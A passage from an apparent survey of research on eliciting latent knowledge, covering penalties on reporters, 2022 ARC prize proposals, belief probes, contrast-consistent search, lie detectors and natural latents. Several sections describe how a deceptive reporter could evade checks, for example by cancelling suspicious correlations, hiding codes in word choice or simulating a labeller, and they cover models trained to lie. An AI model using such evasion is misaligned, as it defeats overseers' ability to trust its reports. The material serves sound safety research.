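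A simulator can be made to work with only one predictor if it stores a copy of that predictor and gives nonsense answers when reading any other. If the copy takes 1,000 units to store, the simulator's penalty rises from 100 to 1,100, so the translator, with a penalty of 300, would still be chosen. But if the predictor takes only 40 units to describe, the simulator's penalty is 140 and it would be chosen instead.

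Critics later found a trick with a lower penalty, which also works when the predictor is complicated. The simulator stores only the predictor's size and gives nonsense answers for any smaller predictor. Storing one number might take one unit, so the penalty falls to about 101.

### A small rulebook and a large world

The copying trick needs a predictor that is short to describe but makes translation difficult. Christiano and colleagues build one from John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

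In the example, this grid is the whole world. Its inhabitants can see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. From these counts they have formed ideas about objects. One type has size 4 and stays still, and another has size 5 and moves diagonally. They call confusing patterns "active", and they know roughly how often active patterns turn into each kind of object.

The predictor considers possible histories of all the cells, discards those that contradict the counts, and forecasts from the rest. When someone asks whether a certain object is at a certain place, the translator looks for the matching pattern of cells in the remaining histories. The simulator forecasts the counts and works out which objects an inhabitant would infer from them.

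The rules fit in three lines however large the grid is, so a simulator needs little space to store them, but it has to update a million cells at every step for one block alone. If the familiar objects consist of larger and larger patterns, the translator's length and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to store each pattern and check every cell in it. The inhabitants' rules about how objects behave grow more slowly. The work of inferring objects from counts also grows more slowly if the counts become coarser as the objects grow. The penalties on complexity, on time and on working with many predictors can therefore all fail in this one world.

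The predictor needs more than three rules, because it also has to specify which starting arrangements are likely. If the inhabitants are patterns in the grid, that specification includes everything the predictor knows about their psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this added complexity makes the penalty work, but say the question isn't completely settled.

### Penalising inconsistency across scenes

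A human simulator treats each scene separately and gives whatever answer the labeller would find convincing, so comparing its answers across scenes might expose it. If two scenes are almost identical but tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. Suppose that in some set of scenes the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera. Some action sequences have an innocent-looking feature, X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location. The predictor has learned that X corrupts the camera's memory, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49% when X is present. The labeller can see X but doesn't know what it does, and still puts the chance of tampering at 1%.

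When X is present, the predictor forecasts that the diamond will *look* safe about half the time. Each time, the simulator reproduces the labeller's inference that either the vault stopped the robber or someone tampered with the camera, with equal probability. Over many scenes, it reports tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25%, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, it would give both in about 6% of scenes. The translator reports tampering in 49% of scenes and a safe diamond in 1%, with no such pattern. A penalty on unexplained negative correlations would therefore favour the translator.

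Results in complexity theory give some reason to expect that cheating would be hard. A weak examiner can verify far more by questioning two powerful witnesses separately than by questioning one, because neither witness knows what the other has said. A reporter that answers questions about randomly chosen scenes is in a similar position, and honesty might be the easiest way for it to keep its answers consistent.

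But a bad reporter could try to look consistent by starting from the simulator's answers, searching for suspicious correlations and adjusting the answers to cancel them. To know which way to adjust them, it has to find out where the labeller's expectations are wrong. Running a huge predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the labeller's might reveal enough of the errors. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They call their argument "very far from watertight", and it doesn't settle whether cheating would take more computation than translating.

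### The circuit distillation prior

A later proposal repairs the penalty on working with many predictors. It measures the size of a reporter or predictor by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it, and gives each circuit a *prior*, a probability that halves with every extra gate. The score of a reporter *f* for the actual predictor *M* is:

p*(f) = p(f) × [f answers correctly] × [f is consistent] × p(M′ = M | f answers correctly when it reads M′)

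Each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the probability of picking the real predictor, *M*, when all we know is that the reporter works with it. A good translator makes this probability high because it works with few predictors.

Storing the predictor's size no longer helps. If a simulator works only with predictors of 1,000 gates, there are still about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so the real one is just as hard to pick out. Checking individual gates doesn't help either, because each check adds at least one gate to the simulator and removes uncertainty about only one of the predictor's gates.

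Without the last factor, the translator wins only if it is smaller than the simulator. With it, the condition becomes:

size of translator < size of simulator + size of the predictor apart from its model of people

With invented sizes of 300 gates for the translator and 100 for the simulator, the translator wins if the rest of the predictor takes 950 gates, since 300 is less than 100 + 950. It loses if the rest takes only 150, since 300 is more than 100 + 150. The proposers therefore claim an improvement, not a solution. They also couldn't rule out a test that identifies the predictor from a few of its gates, which would shrink the bonus to the size of that test.

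Counting gates makes the Game of Life less of a problem. A program can apply one short rule to every cell, but a circuit has to repeat the gates for each cell at each step, so the predictor is no longer small. The proposers think the remaining failures are much less likely under this measure, but they give no argument for this. They also give a mathematical condition but no training method. They expect less from consistency than Christiano and colleagues do, because a reporter could imitate people on the questions people can answer and make up a consistent world for the rest.

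### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new methods and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal could win if none of the counterexamples already published defeated it, so a prize didn't mean that the method worked. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

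One group of entries used pairs of scenes that look the same on camera, where the thief takes the diamond in only one. The simulator gives the same answer for both and the translator doesn't, so these entries rewarded reporters whose answers varied more. But a reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. If the labeller would put the chance of a theft at 30%, this reporter answers "gone" in 30% of such scenes, regardless of which ones contain thefts.

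Other entries required the answers to be *useful*, for example by helping a second AI guess the predictor's activations. A reporter could then hide a code in its choice of words. Limiting it to short answers prevents this, but it could still encode information in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon or, in some cases, whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

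A related design gives the predictor a model of human reasoning, in the hope that the predictor will describe the scene honestly to get useful help from the model. The Alignment Research Center replies that the predictor could instead describe an imaginary room containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. The model of human reasoning would then work out what the computer displays, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

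Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden jumps in a reporter's answers. In a series of hypothetical thefts, the fake screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two camera frames. The translator would give much the same answers throughout, while the simulator would switch from "gone" to "safe" once the screen went up too fast to see. The penalty fails if the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, because a small change to the text, such as inserting the word "not", can describe a very different world.

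Abram Demski's entry used the reporter to edit the predictor. Developers would find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer one question with, say, "the door is open". They would then rerun the later computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers made sense. A bad reporter could check one part of the predictor for signs of such edits. When it found one, it would treat the edit as a coded message ("suppose the door is open") and answer as a person would if that were true.

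Several entrants proposed training a series of reporters alongside increasingly capable predictors. The first predictor might be simple enough that training favors a reporter that translates its knowledge over one that simulates a human's answers, and each later step would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of forecasting. The predictor can phase in the new method gradually, but the reporter needs a complete new translation for it as soon as it affects predictions at all. Simulating a human's answers for that part may be easier to learn.

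Another idea was to train the reporter on labels from increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to a perfect one. But the reporter might learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in training and still fallible. Telling it which evaluator produced each label helps, but the Alignment Research Center expects the reporter to behave badly for evaluators that training could never have produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* implements this idea and worked with a slightly stricter evaluator. This is some evidence against the objection, but only for small increases in strictness.

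### Which counterexamples matter in practice

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can conceive of one way it could fail, but someone training a particular model needs to know which failures are likely. The Game of Life case seems the least worrying, because it requires a predictor with a very short description, and a trained network with billions of separately adjusted parameters probably doesn't have one. The physics example also depends on a predictor whose concepts lie several levels below ours.

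A second-hand simulator requires nothing unusual, at least in a language model. Random answers are also a realistic danger, because a reward for varied answers directly encourages them. The case of the robber who tampers early matters if the reporter can choose when to stop reading the predictor. Developers could make the reporter read a fixed set of activations instead, but that works only if the predictor represents the relevant facts in the same activations from scene to scene.

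The penalties may still be useful in combination. Christiano and colleagues proposed training many reporters with different penalties and data, and rejecting a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails on unfamiliar scenes will most likely fail by saying what a person would say, so even a single report of tampering should be taken seriously. Only one reporter has to report the tampering, so a badly chosen penalty does little harm beyond the reporter trained with it. The rule stops working if training rewards any reporter for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with the others. Christiano and colleagues thought this approach might be enough in practice for ontology identification, but expected that it would almost certainly break down in models large enough to run their own learning or planning processes.

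## Reading a model's beliefs from its internal states

Some researchers have tried to find the internal states that represent a model's beliefs and read them directly. Penalizing size or speed, by contrast, lets developers compare reporters without knowing what the predictor's internal states mean. Research on reading beliefs mostly uses large language models, which contain much information about the world but sometimes write things that contradict that information. Such a method would help the vault's owner only if it found the predictor's own belief about the diamond, rather than its estimate of what a person would say.

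### What would make a state a belief

Economists can infer people's beliefs from the bets they choose. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect winnings, but researchers can inspect and change every number inside it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true and that the model uses to work out what to write. They propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

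*Accuracy* means that the state marks most sentences correctly on subjects the model should know about. A state that got half of all common facts wrong would fail, because it couldn't help explain why the model usually answers such questions well. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, which rules out free will, string theory and much of economics. On settled questions, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being something most Westerners believe.

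*Coherence* means that the marks roughly obey logic and probability, and that rewording a sentence doesn't change its mark. A state fails if it marks "Seven is larger than two" as certain and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as doubtful. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities of the two should still add up to one. However, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a state that tracks "most Westerners believe this" instead of truth would also be roughly coherent.

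*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the state works for every subject. It fails if the method works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities, or if the same pattern of activity means "true" for one subject and "false" for another. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that models seemed to encode truth differently for statements about cities than for the negations of those statements. They treat uniformity as a practical standard, so better tools might reveal a uniformity that current tools miss.

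*Use* means that the model relies on the state as a belief. Suppose it is raining and a user asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers alter the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state may carry information that the model doesn't use. Use is hard to test in general because it depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one can both rely on the same true belief and still give different answers.

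A state that recorded what most people would say could do fairly well on all four standards. It would be accurate on settled facts, roughly coherent, and available for any subject people write about. A language model would also likely use it, since people's opinions help predict what they write. Researchers would need questions that most people get wrong and the model gets right to separate this state from the model's own belief. They could also compare what the two states affect. When a model writes a program, its belief about whether the code will run should affect the code, while its estimate of popular opinion should mainly affect its predictions of what people say.

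### Beliefs, goals and suppositions

An internal state can have the right content without being a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Finding the concepts a system is using isn't enough, because *kill* and *humans* are both active whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has started or has this as a goal. In the vault, a planner might represent "the diamond is gone" because it believes this, is considering a plan that would lead to it, or wants it to happen. A detector for the proposition alone could respond in all three cases.

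Chalmers's long-term aim is to build a *thought logging* system, which would take the computational facts about an AI and list its most important attitudes over time. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. He allows that some entries may be impossible to express in our language and would need new notation. The vault's owner would still need a translation of those entries, so the problem of ontology mismatch would remain.

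Chalmers decides what a state represents using two principles that most philosophical theories of mental content share in some form. The first, *information*, is that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in training. The second, *use*, is that what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it causes. He thinks the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that the use principle often leaves several interpretations open, so a theory probably needs both.

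He also considers the objection that content depends on the environment as well as on the system. One of his replies is that for most purposes we can use a description that depends less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". The vault seems to be an exception, because "the glittering stone on the pedestal" may describe a fake just as well as a diamond, and the owner is asking which of the two is there.

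Existing tools fall well short of producing a thought log. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a model's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers at Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to their model Claude 3 Sonnet. Slightly under half of the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning, although Claude did the interpreting. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified its activity, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. This method can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it mostly doesn't show how the model combines them. The owner couldn't learn who has the diamond from a log that listed "diamond", "vault" and "thief". Chalmers sees a possible next step in work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues. They read the names and countries in a model's activity, then work out which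 belong together, to recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy".

### Probes and the word "not"

The standard tool for reading a particular belief is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. To make one, researchers give the model many true and false statements and record its activity at one layer, usually at the last word. The probe never sees the statements. A linear probe turns the recorded activations *a* into a probability that the statement is true:

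p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *w* gives each activation a weight, *b* is a constant, and the function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels.

Probes work best when researchers know what they are looking for. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the network's activity so that a black square read as white, it chose moves consistent with a white tile there. Chalmers regards such interventions as much better evidence than correlation alone, because they show that a model uses the information as well as containing it. But the researchers could train these probes only because they already knew what was on the board.

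Probes for truth in general had an early setback. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives their probes' accuracy on scientific facts at three of the model's 60 layers. Guessing would score about 50%.

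| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56th | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52nd | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same verdict as the original, so its accuracy would be about 18%. The figures in the third column are between that and chance. The probes in the last column were trained on the original facts plus 550 negated statements about companies, but they still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in the original datasets but almost nowhere else.

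Later researchers dealt with this failure. *Truth is Universal* presents a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex, realistic lies with 95% accuracy. But negation was easy to fix, because anyone can add "not" to a sentence and reverse its label. To stop a probe from learning "people would say this is true", researchers need correctly labeled statements that people confidently get wrong, which the vault's owner can't provide. Even correct labels would record only what is true, whereas a probe for belief needs labels for what the *model* takes to be true, and nobody has a settled procedure for obtaining them.

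### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of searching for a model's beliefs without labels. The idea was that a model's beliefs should be consistent and few other features of its activity would be, so a search for consistency might find the beliefs. This was attractive for eliciting latent knowledge because labellers' mistakes can't affect a method that doesn't use their labels.

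*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) begins by turning each question into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the researchers record its activity. The most obvious difference is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, they subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true. Writing p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for that of the "No" text, the loss for each question is:

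[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term is small when the probe is confident that one of the texts is false. Without it, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything and have a loss of zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of zero. To answer a question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and check whether the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers means "yes", so they chose the option that gave the higher accuracy.

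The researchers tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. On average, it was right 71.2% of the time, excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seemed able to distinguish what a model knew from what it said, but the evidence came from a single model, because the wrong answers hardly affected most of the others.

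### Any yes-or-no feature fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency of this kind does almost nothing to identify knowledge. Any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can produce a probe with zero loss. The probe gives the "Yes" text the rule's number and the "No" text one minus that number, so the two always add up to one and one of them is always zero. A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Reversing such a probe's answers on any chosen set of questions leaves its loss unchanged, provided the loss treats "true" and "false" symmetrically, as a corrected version does.

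Like the argument that answers can easily be made true under some dictionary, these theorems show only that bad solutions exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them. But then any success comes from the limits on the probe and the way the model arranges its activity, rather than from the consistency of knowledge. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS removes the most prominent difference between the texts in each pair, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

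Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With these words added, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The other two methods mostly sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed from one another only in their random starting values.

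They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately, but not the review's actual sentiment. This looks like human simulation, but Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't tell whether the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The prompt used "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer, so a probe that only detected whether the two words matched would give the same results.

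Another of their experiments avoids this explanation because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt contained examples in which she classified texts correctly by topic, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. When the next text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly still gave correct answers. So CCS can detect something that matches a character's view even when nobody has stated that view, although the probe might be combining the topic with the truth instead of reading a model of Alice.

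Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and find the one that represents its knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model can better predict text from the internet if it represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each of these sets of beliefs will be fairly consistent. For the same reason, they doubt that more consistency requirements would help.

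Burns's suggestion might still work in a weaker form. If researchers had a short list of candidates, they could compare them on questions where the model's knowledge was known to differ from the beliefs of the relevant people. But the list is useful only if it contains the model's knowledge, and CCS doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

A fair test needs models that know the right answer but give a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by training eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". For instance, when the prompt contains "Bob", a model trained on addition accepts sums whose first digit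 is one too high, so it accepts 21 + 34 = 65 and rejects 21 + 34 = 55.

The researchers wanted to know whether people who can check only easy questions could get true answers to hard ones from an untruthful model. They trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. For addition, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number. The training questions don't determine whether a probe should learn the correct answer or the model's answer, because the two are the same in Alice's contexts and differ in Bob's.

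The probes mostly continued to give the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC and calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, their AUROCs averaged 0.53 and 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on labeled contrast pairs, recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of a little under 0.8. When the probe didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%. Excluding two subjects where the floor and ceiling were too close for the percentage to mean much, results ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging sentiment.

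CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it used questions from both contexts without labels, which is its intended use. It therefore worked better when somebody had already selected questions on which the model was truthful.

The probes also worked best in the middle layers. In later layers it became harder to predict whether a probe would follow the truth or the model's output. A developer can therefore choose the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best layer's probe on questions people can check. Mallen and colleagues used a rule of this kind, which doesn't require labels for the hard questions.

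For the vault's owner, this is the most encouraging evidence from probes. It shows that training a model to say false things doesn't always erase or hide the true answer, and that a simple probe can sometimes find that answer on questions harder than any it was trained on. Mallen and colleagues add that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people or the model, as long as it makes different mistakes.

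But Alice's answers are both true and what a well-informed person would say, so the experiments couldn't separate those two things. They only separated truth from Bob's opinions. The researchers also trained each model on Alice's correct answers, whereas nobody can train the vault's predictor on correct answers about hidden tampering. In one experiment, they trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, then tested them in Alice's, where the model answers correctly. These probes didn't follow the model's output either, so a probe trained on a labeller's systematic mistakes may keep giving that labeller's answers even when the model gives the right ones.

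### Lie detectors in 2026

By 2026 researchers had tried many kinds of probe on much larger models, but the problem of telling beliefs from other features remained. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were probes, including a new type that uses a follow-up question. The third used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and the fourth was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When prompts gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models.

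The detectors did worse on models that had learned to lie in training. Cooney tested 13 of these models and checked their written reasoning to confirm that they believed the opposite of what they said. Both probes and the word-probability method became much less accurate. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, but this is partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

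One possible reason for the drop is that a prompt that encourages lying leaves its own traces in the model's activity. A detector could learn to recognise that a model is playing a dishonest role without reading its beliefs about the subject, and would then have less evidence to use when the lying came from training. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures in role-play and failures from spurious correlations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for particular kinds of deception.

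A lie detector can also miss deception that involves no lie. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, a vault system could report that the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal, and a perfect truth probe would mark this as true even if the diamond were gone. The owner could avoid this by applying the probe to "The diamond is in the vault" instead of to the system's own report. That is closer to eliciting latent knowledge than to lie detection, but it requires a probe that reads the model's belief about a sentence the model didn't write.

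### Models that describe activity in words

Each probe has to be trained for a single question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain their own activations in words. An activation oracle takes recorded activations and a question in English, such as what the model is thinking about, and writes an answer. After training on a varied set of tasks, the oracles could also handle kinds of activations and questions unlike those in training. They matched or outperformed the best existing interpretability methods on tests of whether a method can uncover hidden facts about a model. The experiments included models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku.

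An oracle closely resembles the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined, and unlike a probe, it can take questions that nobody anticipated. It also makes the human simulator a realistic concern, because an oracle is itself a language model and has learned a great deal about what people would say. It could use the recorded activity only to work out what the original text was about, and then answer from general knowledge. Given activity from a predictor that has processed an hour of peaceful footage, it might reply that the diamond is safe because such stories usually end that way.

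Researchers could help detect this by giving an ordinary copy of the model the original text instead of the predictor's activity and asking it the same question. If the oracle did no better than this copy, there would be no evidence that it was reading the predictor's conclusions. Researchers could also alter how the predictor's internal state represents one fact, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the oracle's answer changed with the predictor's forecast.

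Researchers could run a stronger test by training a model on an invented fact that appears nowhere else, and training it to deny knowing that fact. An oracle made from a copy without this training could name the fact only by reading it from the trained model's internal activity. The censored Chinese models used in the experiments on honesty training provide a weaker test of this kind, because the facts they suppress are public and an oracle might already know them.

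Even a perfect score on planted secrets would leave two cases untested. People don't hold a confident false opinion about the secret, so the test can't show whether the oracle would report the model's belief or the popular one when the two differ. The researchers also had to write the secret down to plant it, so it is already in human concepts, while a predictor's knowledge of how some sequence of actions corrupts a camera may not be.

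### Learning from interpretability experts

The author who argued that training would select the wrong dictionary proposed another source of labels, the judgement of interpretability experts. The reporter would start with small parts of the predictor and move on to larger ones, in the hope of learning the experts' methods well enough to apply them anywhere. It would answer the questions the owner cares about, such as where the diamond is according to the predictor, only at the end.

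The author also proposes that the reporter follow the predictor throughout its training, an idea that comes from causal theories of reference. If developers know that the predictor is about to train on pictures of cats, they can watch for a new set of connections that responds to cats, label it, and track it from then on. The reporter would therefore receive the predictor's earlier states, its own earlier interpretations of them, and the past, present and upcoming training data. A small, early predictor should be easier to understand than the finished one. The author recognises that the predictor might reorganise its concepts suddenly, as sciences sometimes do, but hopes that no change would be so complete that the reporter loses track of them.

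An activation oracle is the closest existing system to this reporter. Both learn to explain internal states from many labelled examples and then have to generalise, but their labels differ. Developers can easily produce huge numbers of labels for an oracle when they already know the answer, such as what text the model was reading. The oracle can learn to match these labels without learning how the model uses a state. The reporter's labels would come from experts, who could change a state and see what happened. Those labels would therefore depend on the model's structure, but they would be slow to produce. The author admits that interpretability has a long way to go before the plan is practical.

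Experts would also have to distinguish the predictor's belief about the diamond from its model of what the owner will think. Even if they couldn't check what happened in the room, they could trace what each internal state affects. If the predictor forecasts that the fake screen will rip, the state that leads it to forecast an empty pedestal is a good candidate for a belief about the diamond. A state that affects only its forecasts of what people say about the vault is more likely to be about people's opinions.

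## Whether human and machine concepts share enough structure to be matched

Experts could label a predictor's states far more easily if the predictor divided up the world roughly as people do. If any good learner in our world ended up with concepts like *diamond*, *vault* and *thief*, and related them to one another much as we do, the intended dictionary would be the one that matched each of the predictor's concepts to the human concept with similar relations. That dictionary would probably also be short, so the complexity penalty might favour it, although the penalty fails when the predictor's concepts are very different from ours.

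Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite everyday evidence for the hope that human and machine concepts can be matched. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they heard it. People also seem to recognise much of what interpretability tools find inside neural networks. But, as Quine argued, two models can make the same predictions with quite different internal structures, so the next system might not have concepts that people recognise. Wentworth and Lorell therefore looked for conditions that would guarantee that one model's concepts can be translated into another's.

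### Natural latents

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to know when Bob's latents are sure to contain enough information to work out hers. The answer depends on two conditions on her latent, Λ:

- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
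- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets them. We can measure it in any small region, and once we know it, knowing how the molecules move in one region barely helps us predict how they move in a distant one.

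A coin of unknown bias is a simpler example. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias accounts for everything the two batches have in common, so it mediates between them. Carol can also estimate the bias to within about three percentage points from either batch alone, so the bias is roughly redundant. If the first batch has 700 heads, the second will probably have about 700 too, and both suggest a bias near 0.7.

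Other latents meet only one of the conditions. Whether the coin favours heads is roughly redundant, since Carol can nearly always tell from either batch. But it doesn't mediate, because even once she knows the coin favours heads, 900 heads in one batch makes 900 in the other more likely than 600. The complete record of the first batch trivially mediates, because someone who has it can learn nothing more from that batch, but it isn't redundant, as nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch.

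Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. Both batches contain the redundant information, and the mediator accounts for everything they share, so the mediator must contain it too. The result also holds approximately. If Carol starts out thinking every bias equally likely, then after seeing the second batch she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias between 0.47 and 0.53, for which both sides are almost equally likely to be the majority.

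This implies the guarantee about translation. If Alice's latent is natural, any mediating latent that Bob uses determines it. No other kind of latent guarantees this, because Bob might use the whole of X₁ or the whole of X₂ as his latent, and Alice needs one that she could compute from either. If both of them use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

In the vault example, Alice is the owner and Bob is the predictor. Only the owner's concept has to be natural, which helps because the owner can check this without understanding the predictor. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Bob's latent may be the raw record of the first batch of flips, so translating it could mean estimating the bias from those flips, which is the kind of work the owner hoped the predictor had already done. Wentworth and Lorell agree that the agents would still have to find out which words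 go with which latents.

The result also assumes that the two sides make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things, and that the predictor's latents explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. A predictor that relies on many overlapping correlations may have no such latents.

Tampering causes a further problem. If X₁ and X₂ are two stretches of footage and a perfect fake hides the theft, both show a diamond whether or not it is still there, so the natural latent over this footage is the picture. To make the diamond's presence a natural latent, the owner would need at least two separate observations that a theft would change, such as the reading on a scale under the pedestal and the result of searching the thief's bag.

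Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't imply that learners will use them when they do. Wentworth and Lorell expect that learners often will. They argue that a system that can carry only a little information from one part of the world to its forecasts about another should keep the smallest latent sufficient for those forecasts, which is the natural latent if one exists. They present this as an intuition, so experiments are needed to find out whether real networks learn the same concepts.

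### Whether separately trained networks converge

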